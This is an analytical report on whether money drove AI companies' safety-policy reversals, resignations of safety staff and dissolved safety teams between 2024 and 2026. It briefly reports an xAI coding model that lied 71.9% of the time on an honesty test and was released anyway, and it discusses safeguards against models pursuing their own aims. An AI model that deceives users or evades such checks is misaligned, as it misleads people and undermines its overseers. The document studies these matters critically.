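A company desperate for money could decide that the fine was worth paying. The maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a deliberate breach would also bring bad publicity and attention from regulators, and a company could avoid most of that by publishing a few vague pages on time. If financial pressure affects safety documents from now on, it will probably lead to more thin cards than missing ones.

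## Policy reversals matched against contracts and revenue

Companies also change their safety rules openly, by publishing new wording. A rewritten rule is easier to study than a system card with little detail, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and date the change.

### How to match a change with money

1. Quote the old and new wording briefly, and note what the company may now do that it couldn't do before.
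2. Record when the new wording took effect.
3. List the contracts, funding rounds and revenue news in a window fixed beforehand, such as 90 days on either side.
4. Write down the company's stated reason.
5. Check whether the old wording would have blocked any of the deals, including deals signed after the window closed.

The most important step is checking whether the money depended on the policy change. Suppose Larkspur drops a ban on surveillance work in March and raises $10 billion in April. Unless the investors disliked the ban, they would have invested anyway. A police surveillance contract signed in April would be better evidence of financial pressure, because the ban would have prohibited it.

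A contract that motivated a policy reversal may come a year or more after it, because sales staff can't easily negotiate for work that their own company forbids. But the longer an observer waits, the more likely it is that the company will sign some deal that nobody had in mind when the rule changed. The order of events can help rule out explanations. A contract signed after the change can explain it only if managers expected or hoped for that contract, while one signed before could explain the change but doesn't prove that it did.

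The table applies the method to six changes.

| Change | Date | Financial news within 90 days | Later deal the old rule might have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its explicit military ban | 10 Jan 2024 | Staff share sale, Feb 2024 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200m, 16 Jun 2025 |
| Google drops its weapons pledge | 4 Feb 2025 | Annual results, same day | Pentagon contract worth up to $200m, 14 Jul 2025 |
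| OpenAI says it may adjust safeguards if a rival does without them | 15 Apr 2025 | $40bn round, 15 days before | |
| Anthropic decides to seek Gulf investment | Memo leaked 21 Jul 2025 | $13bn round, 43 days after | |
| OpenAI announces advertising | 16 Jan 2026 | $110bn of funding, 42 days after | |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | 24 Feb 2026 | $30bn round, 12 days before | |

All six changes have a match in the third column, but as with release dates, the window is so wide that almost any change would have one. For example, Anthropic also revised its safety framework on 31 March 2025, 28 days after a $3.5 billion round. That revision mostly clarified which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and few people would suspect investors of asking for it.

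### Military work at OpenAI and Google

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then dropped those words but still told customers not to "develop or use weapons". It said it wanted simple rules that people could remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

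The Pentagon contract came 523 days later. It covered prototypes for "warfighting" as well as office work, so the old wording would almost certainly have blocked it. That makes the contract a better match than the share sale. However, $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed. Even the full amount was about 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $10 billion at the time.

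A company would have had to remove the ban whether it wanted defence revenue or only wanted to work with DARPA. The breadth of the change is slightly more informative, because OpenAI could have made an exception for cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Dropping the whole phrase fits a desire for more government business slightly better, though it also fits the stated aim of simplifying the rules. A shortage of cash is a poor explanation, because the change brought in almost no money for more than a year.

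Google pledged in 2018 not to build weapons or other technology mainly intended to injure people, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Google executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They were describing rivalry between countries, so their statement is not quite an admission that Google was racing other companies.

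Alphabet, Google's parent, published its annual results on the same day. It had made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, but its cloud business had earned less in the last quarter than analysts expected, and the shares fell the next day. The timing is consistent with financial pressure, since managers know their sales before the public does, but a company with $100 billion of profit doesn't need a contract worth less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. Google may still have wanted to grow its cloud business by selling to armed forces.

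By then Google's pledge was also unusual. OpenAI had dropped its ban, Meta had opened its models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic was supplying them through the software company Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. Anthropic kept some limits on military use, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Four companies with very different finances accepted the same kind of contract, so accepting one is little evidence that a company was short of money.

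### Anthropic and Gulf money

Executives rarely give a financial reason for changing a principle, but Dario Amodei did in a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the message, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

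Amodei estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. This comes close to answering the counterfactual question, because if Anthropic had been able to raise as much elsewhere, it would presumably have avoided a choice that its chief executive disliked. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion round six weeks after the leak. Anthropic (2026) announced that the fund invested again in February 2026, in a $30 billion round co-led by MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund.

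The memo is the most direct evidence available on this subject, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. Anthropic wanted the money to keep up with its rivals, so competition created the financial need. Choosing an investor is also not a safety decision by itself, though it could lead to one if the investor gained influence over how Anthropic tests or releases models. Amodei wrote that he wanted purely financial investment, but he worried that the hope of future funding could give investors some soft power. No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has asked Anthropic to change a safety rule.

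### OpenAI's clause about rivals, and its advertising

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, prohibited the company from releasing a model if the risk remained high after safeguards. The revision of 15 April 2025 added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

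Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced its $40 billion round. The timing is much less informative than the clause itself, which depends on a rival's actions and not on OpenAI's revenue or cash. This wording is more likely if OpenAI was racing its rivals than if it was under financial pressure. A company that mainly wanted to save money would prefer an exception it could use regardless of what its rivals did. But publishing such an exception would look terrible, so a company with financial motives might also mention only competitors.

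Advertising is a change of business model, but it can affect safety indirectly. A company that sells ads earns more when people use its chatbot for longer, and OpenAI had already found that some safety measures reduced use. In May 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and said he found the combination of ads and AI unsettling. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads for US users of its free and cheapest plans. It said this would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits, and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. It also excluded users under 18 and sensitive subjects such as mental health.

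OpenAI clearly had financial reasons to sell ads, but a need for growth explains the decision better than a shortage of cash. It had delayed the ads only weeks earlier, and investors were about to provide $110 billion. Altman's phrase is weak evidence that OpenAI had run out of alternatives. He had softened his view during 2025, and a company may start selling ads simply because it has hundreds of millions of users who don't pay.

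### Anthropic's pause pledge

The Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, is Anthropic's safety framework. The first version, from September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic also promised in that version to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

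Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had exceptions. Anthropic could use temporary measures while it prepared the full safeguards, and it had reserved the right to loosen its requirements if other developers went ahead without similar ones.

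Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists demanding safeguards for the industry but says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
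- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all the developers of comparable models can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic also added requirements to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. The goals are public targets rather than hard commitments, and the company will grade itself on them.

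#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish.

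The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models became more dangerous, but found that they were more interested in growth and competitiveness. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

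Another argument in the policy is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made the same point to TIME, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Semafor).

Anthropic also discussed cost in its explanation, saying it had introduced its current safeguards at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but that this might not be true of later ones. The policy acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These passages show that Anthropic considered the expense, but not that it would have kept the pledge if it had had more money.

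#### What critics replied

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on a watchdog group's record of such changes, Gallagher argues that companies can't be trusted to write their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, as saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative could be a very damaging slowdown. Karnofsky argued for removing the pledge on the grounds that people assess risks more honestly when the answer doesn't threaten the company. Gallagher treats the same pressure as evidence that commercial stakes weaken safety rules. Both can be right, because removing the pledge makes an honest assessment less damaging to the company but also removes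 the protection the pledge was meant to provide.

Gallagher also cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They expected investors and suppliers of computing power to refuse to fund a company whose safety commitments reduced their returns. A prediction made 19 months in advance deserves more credit than an explanation offered afterwards. But anyone who expected companies to race would have predicted the same outcome, so it doesn't show that investors caused it. Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", which attributes the failure to competition.

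She also complains that, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it instead of submitting the RSP. Only that vague document had legal force. The RSP's detailed promises were voluntary, which made it easier for Anthropic to drop the pledge two months later without breaking the law. This is weak evidence of financial pressure, since a company might want that freedom for reasons other than money.

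#### What the funding round adds

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that led the round with the investment firm Coatue, confirmed this the same day. If Anthropic had dropped its expensive promise only to survive, it would more likely have done so before the round than twelve days after.

The dates alone don't settle this, because Anthropic probably decided on the change before announcing it. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, when the company was far smaller. The company's accounts are stronger evidence. Anthropic held $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, nearly three times what it had spent on computing and infrastructure that year, so it could easily have afforded a delay of some months even without the new round.

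The funding round is evidence against a shortage of cash but not against a need for growth, which it may have increased. Investors valued Anthropic at 27 times its run rate of $14 billion, which the company told them had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At tenfold annual growth, $14 billion becomes about $44 billion in six months, so a six-month freeze in sales would leave the run rate about $30 billion below that path. A pause in training wouldn't completely freeze sales, because customers could still use the existing models, but some would leave for better ones. Anthropic had also agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and it would have to pay for such contracts during a pause.

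Anthropic said it would use the funds for frontier research and infrastructure, which would help it race faster, so the money isn't evidence against racing as an explanation.

The other two promises to delay offer a better test. A delay costs Anthropic sales whether or not it is ahead, but it lets a rival take the lead only when a rival is close. Anthropic kept the promise that applies when it is clearly ahead and dropped the one that applies when rivals are close and less careful. This fits a concern about racing, because a company whose main aim was to protect revenue would have wanted to drop both. The test isn't conclusive, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. In a close race it may never have one, so keeping the promise may have lost it few sales.

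Racing is therefore the best-supported motive. A need for growth is nearly as well supported and hard to separate from it. Product reasoning probably also contributed, since the tests were ambiguous and some of the promised security didn't exist. The financial explanation would be much stronger with evidence that investors had discussed the pledge before they paid, or that Anthropic had released a dangerous model even when it was clearly ahead.

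The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, six days before Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. An observer who counted every revision as a reversal would treat this as another match without checking whether version 3.3 loosened anything.

An earlier revision was small but suspicious. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to adopt, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly didn't depend on theft. These reasons may be sound, but the timing suggests that the approaching launch influenced when Anthropic made the change, and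 perhaps whether it did. The timing doesn't show whether money, rivals or the state of the product had determined the launch date.

### Rules that change without new wording

Comparing two versions of a policy misses cases where a company keeps a rule but interprets it more loosely. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, as highly capable at hacking. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

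xAI's framework of August 2025 said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a programming model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. For cases like these, the date to match with financial news is the release date, since the text stayed the same.

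### Changes after a revenue shortfall

A revenue shortfall should be more informative than a funding round, because it leaves managers with less money than they had planned for. OpenAI is the obvious company to examine, since it missed its user goal for the end of 2025 and then its revenue targets in early 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) cites an April Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Roytburg (2026) writes that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly grown nervous about how much computing power Sam Altman wanted. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% the day after the Journal's report.

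Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned" on buying as much computing power as they could, in a statement quoted in Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as CFO Raises Concerns*. In the quoted remarks, they denied disagreeing about spending but gave no sales figures that would contradict the missed targets.

Two of OpenAI's decisions came close in time to these shortfalls. The company announced advertising 16 days after the deadline for its user goal. But it was already working on ads before the code red delayed them in December, so the missed goal can't have prompted the plan, though it may have made managers more eager to carry it out.

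The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is hard to attribute to OpenAI's missed monthly targets because of the timing. The targets were missed in 2026 and the model came out on 5 February, so OpenAI could have known about January's sales at most, and it must have been preparing the release before then. But OpenAI was losing customers who program to Anthropic, and it read its own safety rules generously in order to release a programming model. That loss of customers may have begun earlier, and could have hurried OpenAI for both financial and competitive reasons.

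After April, the public record contains little evidence that the shortfall led OpenAI to loosen its safety rules. Winding down Sora saved money but didn't loosen any safety rules. OpenAI's most visible safety decisions later in the year were to pause some training and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and both probably reduced its revenue. Those decisions followed security incidents and poor test results, so they don't prove that the shortfall didn't influence other decisions.

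The current evidence linking revenue shortfalls to weaker safety rules at OpenAI is therefore weak. It covers one company over a few months, which is too little to establish a pattern, and outsiders don't know exactly which targets OpenAI missed or when its managers first expected to miss them. A much better test would use the quarterly results that Anthropic must now publish. An observer could list every quarter in which revenue fell short of Anthropic's own forecast, then compare the changes to its safety framework and usage rules in the 90 days after those quarters with the changes in the 90 days after quarters that met the forecast.

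## Departing staff and dissolved safety teams

A company can weaken its safety rules without changing them if it loses the people who apply them. Some of these people publicly explain why they left. Very few have said that their company put money before safety, though critics often treat such resignations as evidence that it did.

### The reasons leavers give

The table sorts nine departures by the main reason each person gave. The governance category covers complaints about who controls a decision and whether its limits are binding.

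| Leaver | Employer and date | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Product priorities |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Personal: more hands-on research |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Personal: freedom to publish, independence |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | Racing |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Money: advertising revenue |
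| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Personal values, with unspecified pressures at work |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Governance: no binding limits on military use |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI, July 2026 | Personal: to work on safe AI outside a large developer |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Racing |

Only Hitzig made money central to her reasons for leaving. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She resigned in the week OpenAI began testing ads. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads can help pay for them. But she objected that users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertisers could use this to manipulate them. The Decoder's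 *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* stresses that she did not believe OpenAI would keep its promises about ads. She expected the first ads to follow the company's rules but thought the revenue would later tempt it to override them.

Hitzig's argument is therefore a forecast, not testimony that money had already changed a safety decision. Outsiders can check it. If OpenAI drops its ban on ads near sensitive subjects after a disappointing quarter, her forecast will be much more credible.

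Leike's complaint is the best known. He jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his charge that safety had come second to "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Computing power costs money, but Leike was complaining about how OpenAI divided the computing power it had. A rich company would have faced the same choice if it couldn't buy enough chips or was racing Google.

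Adler, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, called the race to artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble". He argued that even a developer that wanted to be careful would face rivals willing to cut corners. Coxon made a similar argument about Anthropic, saying that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes seriously enough.

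Sharma's letter is harder to classify. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not just AI. He also described pressures to "set aside what matters most" (quoted by TinyFish) and said he would study poetry. His letter came out days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round, but he didn't blame investors, and he wrote that he had seen such pressures in himself and in society as well as at the company.

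At Google DeepMind, the stated reason for leaving was military work. Turner left after Google signed a Pentagon deal that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Google says it still opposes autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes two more departures in October 2026, by Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified use. Google has ample cash, so a resignation over principle does not by itself show that a company is short of money.

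Some departing staff expressed no disagreement with their employer, though they may have had one privately. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and return to technical work, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves ChatGPT maker for rival Anthropic*. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

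Few departing staff cite financial reasons, but this is only weak evidence that finances didn't matter. Safety researchers rarely see their company's cash forecasts, but they do see rivals' launches and notice when another team gets the chips they asked for. If a company hurried to meet a revenue target, a safety researcher there might honestly attribute the hurry to a race with rivals or a preference for products, because that is how it looked to them.

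### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave and explain why are not a representative sample of staff. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described those who left as "individually giving up". Those who stayed may have been more satisfied, or may have thought they could do more good from inside. Either way, interviews with leavers alone would exaggerate how unhappy the original group was.

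Safety staff departures can be part of wider turnover. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of OpenAI's head of safety systems, head of ethics and chief futurist alongside those of its former chief operating officer and chief revenue officer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also lost the head of its video app, the vice president of its science group and a technology chief in April. To show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast, an observer would need to know how many safety staff and how many other staff the company had at the start of the year. Kokotajlo's figures come closer to this than a list of prominent departures does. At an ordinary turnover of, say, 15% a year, a group of 30 would lose four or five people, not 14.

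Many departing staff join competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, and TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024) placed him among several prominent researchers who moved because they thought OpenAI cared more about short-term commercial success. An earlier group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A person who has just joined a rival benefits if customers, recruits and investors think less of the old employer. But that person may also have chosen the rival because the criticism is true, so the move is a reason to treat the criticism with caution, not to dismiss it.

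Other former staff stay quiet because of their contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The silence of someone who left either company before then is almost no evidence that they were content.

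Shares can have the same effect without a contract. They usually vest, meaning that the company hands them over in stages, so an employee who resigns early gives some up. Someone due to receive a large batch soon has a good reason to delay resigning. Even people who own their shares outright usually can't sell them freely until the company lists or arranges a sale, and they lose money if public criticism lowers the company's value in the meantime.

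People who stay have financial interests too. Achiam testified for OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, while still its chief futurist. He said he had called Musk's approach to AI reckless at a staff meeting in 2018. When Musk's lawyers asked about his finances, he confirmed that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar. The stake doesn't make his account of the meeting false, and some 50 to 60 other people attended it. But outsiders learn less about a company's commitment to safety from someone with $10 million invested in it than from someone with no stake. Achiam left two months after testifying and told staff that no single incident had prompted his departure, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

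Publicity distorts the record further. Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views within days, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why it spread when so many similar warnings had not. The view count is not evidence of what Coxon knew. Coverage of new departures also repeats old quotations. Leike's remark about "shiny products" reappeared in 2026 in coverage of Turner's resignation and of a reorganisation at OpenAI, so a reader could easily count one complaint from 2024 three times.

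### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement by an individual, like one by a company, deserves more weight if making it harms the speaker's interests. US courts use a similar idea. They generally exclude second-hand statements, but admit one if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

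Suppose two people say that Larkspur cut its tests to be ready for a funding round. One is a tester who owns $10 million in Larkspur shares, and the other is a former tester who now runs a competitor. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Speaks out if the claim is true | Speaks out if it is false | Likelihood ratio if the person speaks | Ratio if the person is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
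| Shareholder | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Competitor | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.5 |

The shareholder's accusation is much stronger evidence than the competitor's. The competitor's silence is more informative than the shareholder's, because the competitor had every reason to speak, while a shareholder would probably keep quiet whether or not the claim was true. So it is mildly informative that Leike, who has worked for a rival since 2024, criticized OpenAI's priorities but did not say in his resignation posts that it was running out of money.

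Coxon's case shows why these interests need careful analysis. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He gave up what could have been a large sum, which is good evidence that he believed what he said. After leaving, though, he had no Anthropic shares to lose by criticising the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so his criticism of OpenAI went against his financial interest, while his criticism of Anthropic might have helped his investment in a competitor.

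Coxon's most valuable statement may be his concession to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would have to cut corners later. The concession weakens his own case, and he had nothing obvious to gain by making it. But four months is a short time, and he worked on training models, so he may not have seen every decision about testing them.

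Two people who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of his warning. One was Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there. According to Nolan, Marks wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building dangerous technology because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This was an awkward thing for an employee to say while Anthropic was preparing its IPO, and it is one of the few statements in which an insider directly names commercial pressure. But Marks was explaining why companies build such systems at all. He didn't say that money had changed any particular safety decision, or how much it mattered compared with fear of competitors.

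Giving something up is evidence of sincerity, but not of knowledge. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (He eventually kept them.) Few people would do that for a claim they doubted. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful, but the reliability of that judgement depends on what he saw of its managers, not on how much he was willing to give up.

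### Teams that companies closed or moved

When a whole team disappears, outsiders have more evidence than one person's account. The table lists nine cases. A blank cell means the detail is unconfirmed.

| Date | Team and size | Company-wide cuts at the time | Where the people and duties went | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Twitter, ethical AI | About half of 7,500 staff | Twitter laid off nearly the whole team | Losses of over $4m a day |
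| Mar 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society: 7, down from about 30 | 10,000 jobs, about 5% | Team laid off; a central office and product teams kept the duties | Put the work inside product teams |
| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | About 21,000 jobs over the previous year | Mostly to generative AI products | Bring staff closer to products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | None known | Other research teams | Integrate safety across research |
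| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | None known | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams | |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment: 7 | None known | Other teams | Routine reorganisation |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI, safety systems | Some projects closed | Now reports to a head of research and safety | Involve safety staff earlier |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | Some projects closed | Senior staff in existing teams, split by subject | "Streamlining" |
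| Aug 2026 | Google DeepMind, AI responsibility: 90 | | Google's global affairs department | |

A team's name can give the wrong idea of its work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described it as a team that explained the company's mission to the public and to staff. If TechCrunch was right, closing the team probably removed no safety tests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams. AGI Readiness, which Brundage led, advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Even so, Rosie Campbell, who later gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit, named its closure as one reason she left.

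In OpenAI's most recent case, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe specialists in charge of separate risks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out, but they differ on whether that still counts as a team.

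### Telling a cut from a reorganisation

Three checks help tell cost-cutting from a change in who reports to whom: whether safety lost more staff than the rest of the company, whether its budget and computing power moved with its people, and whether anyone kept the authority to delay a release.

Staff cuts are hard to interpret when a team is small. Suppose Larkspur lays off 100 of its 1,000 employees, and its safety team has 20 people. If it chose the 100 at random, the safety team would lose two people on average and three or more about a third of the time, so a loss of three is very weak evidence that managers singled the team out. The team would lose six or more only about 1% of the time, so a loss of six would strongly suggest that they had.

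Layoffs across a company suggest that money was tight, while an unusually large cut to safety suggests that managers valued it less than other work, which can happen at a rich company too. If Larkspur had to cut every team by 10% to stay solvent, financial pressure reduced its safety work even though it cut safety no more than other work.

Elon Musk had just bought Twitter with about $13 billion of debt when he cut half its staff, saying the company's losses left him no choice. Twitter laid off nearly all of its ethical AI team but only about 15% of its trust and safety department, which handles abuse and harmful posts. Financial pressure explains why Twitter cut half its staff, but not why trust and safety kept a much larger share of its people than ethical AI did. That difference depended on what the new owner thought the company needed.

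Microsoft is a clearer case of a rich company removing a safety team. It was making around $70 billion of profit a year when it laid off all seven remaining members of its ethics and society team, while cutting about 5% of its staff. It had moved most of the team's 30 or so members elsewhere by October 2022. In a recording of a meeting that month, obtained by Platformer, a vice president said that senior executives were putting heavy pressure on him to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. This supports racing or a desire for growth as the motive, and makes a shortage of cash very unlikely.

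The same case shows why an observer should check again a year after a reorganisation. Microsoft first called the change a reorganisation and said the work was evolving, but five months later it closed what was left of the team. A company can also shrink a scattered team without any announcement, by not replacing people who leave.

Computing power often matters more to safety researchers than headcount, and outsiders can rarely track it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's total capacity later grew tenfold, the full amount would have been 2% of the new total. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people who said that the team never came close to getting 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. If they were right, the team lacked the promised computing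 power well before OpenAI dissolved it. No public figures show how much computing power its members had in their new teams.

Cost-cutting is a poor explanation for the two changes of July 2026, based on the public evidence. Even if the Preparedness team had 30 people who each cost $2 million a year (both invented figures), closing it would have saved $60 million, or 0.15% of OpenAI's $40 billion run rate. OpenAI doesn't seem to have laid anyone off, so it saved much less. It had also recently completed a share buyback worth nearly $7 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

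OpenAI more plausibly wanted to look efficient before an IPO. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that OpenAI called the Preparedness change part of a "streamlining" process. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests". OpenAI also closed Sora and later broke up its robotics team, moving the researchers into the main research group and the hardware staff elsewhere. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, links the robotics change to pressure to control spending before an IPO, though OpenAI said its general models had made a separate robotics team unnecessary. OpenAI's similar treatment of robotics and safety suggests that it was reorganising the whole company rather than targeting safety, but financial pressure could have prompted the reorganisation.

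OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led part of research. She is now responsible for both progress on new models and the safety checks that could delay them. Critics quoted by The Next Web argued that a safety team inside research has less power to stop a product than one that reports separately.

Under the new structure, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so someone at the company could still stop a launch. OpenAI has not said whether safety staff made those decisions or senior executives made them after embarrassing security incidents.

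### The case for spreading safety staff across products

Companies that break up a safety team usually say its members will do more good closer to the products. Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A safety team that first sees a model two weeks before release can usually only approve the model or cause an expensive delay. A safety researcher who works with the developers from the start may be able to change the training while that is still cheap.

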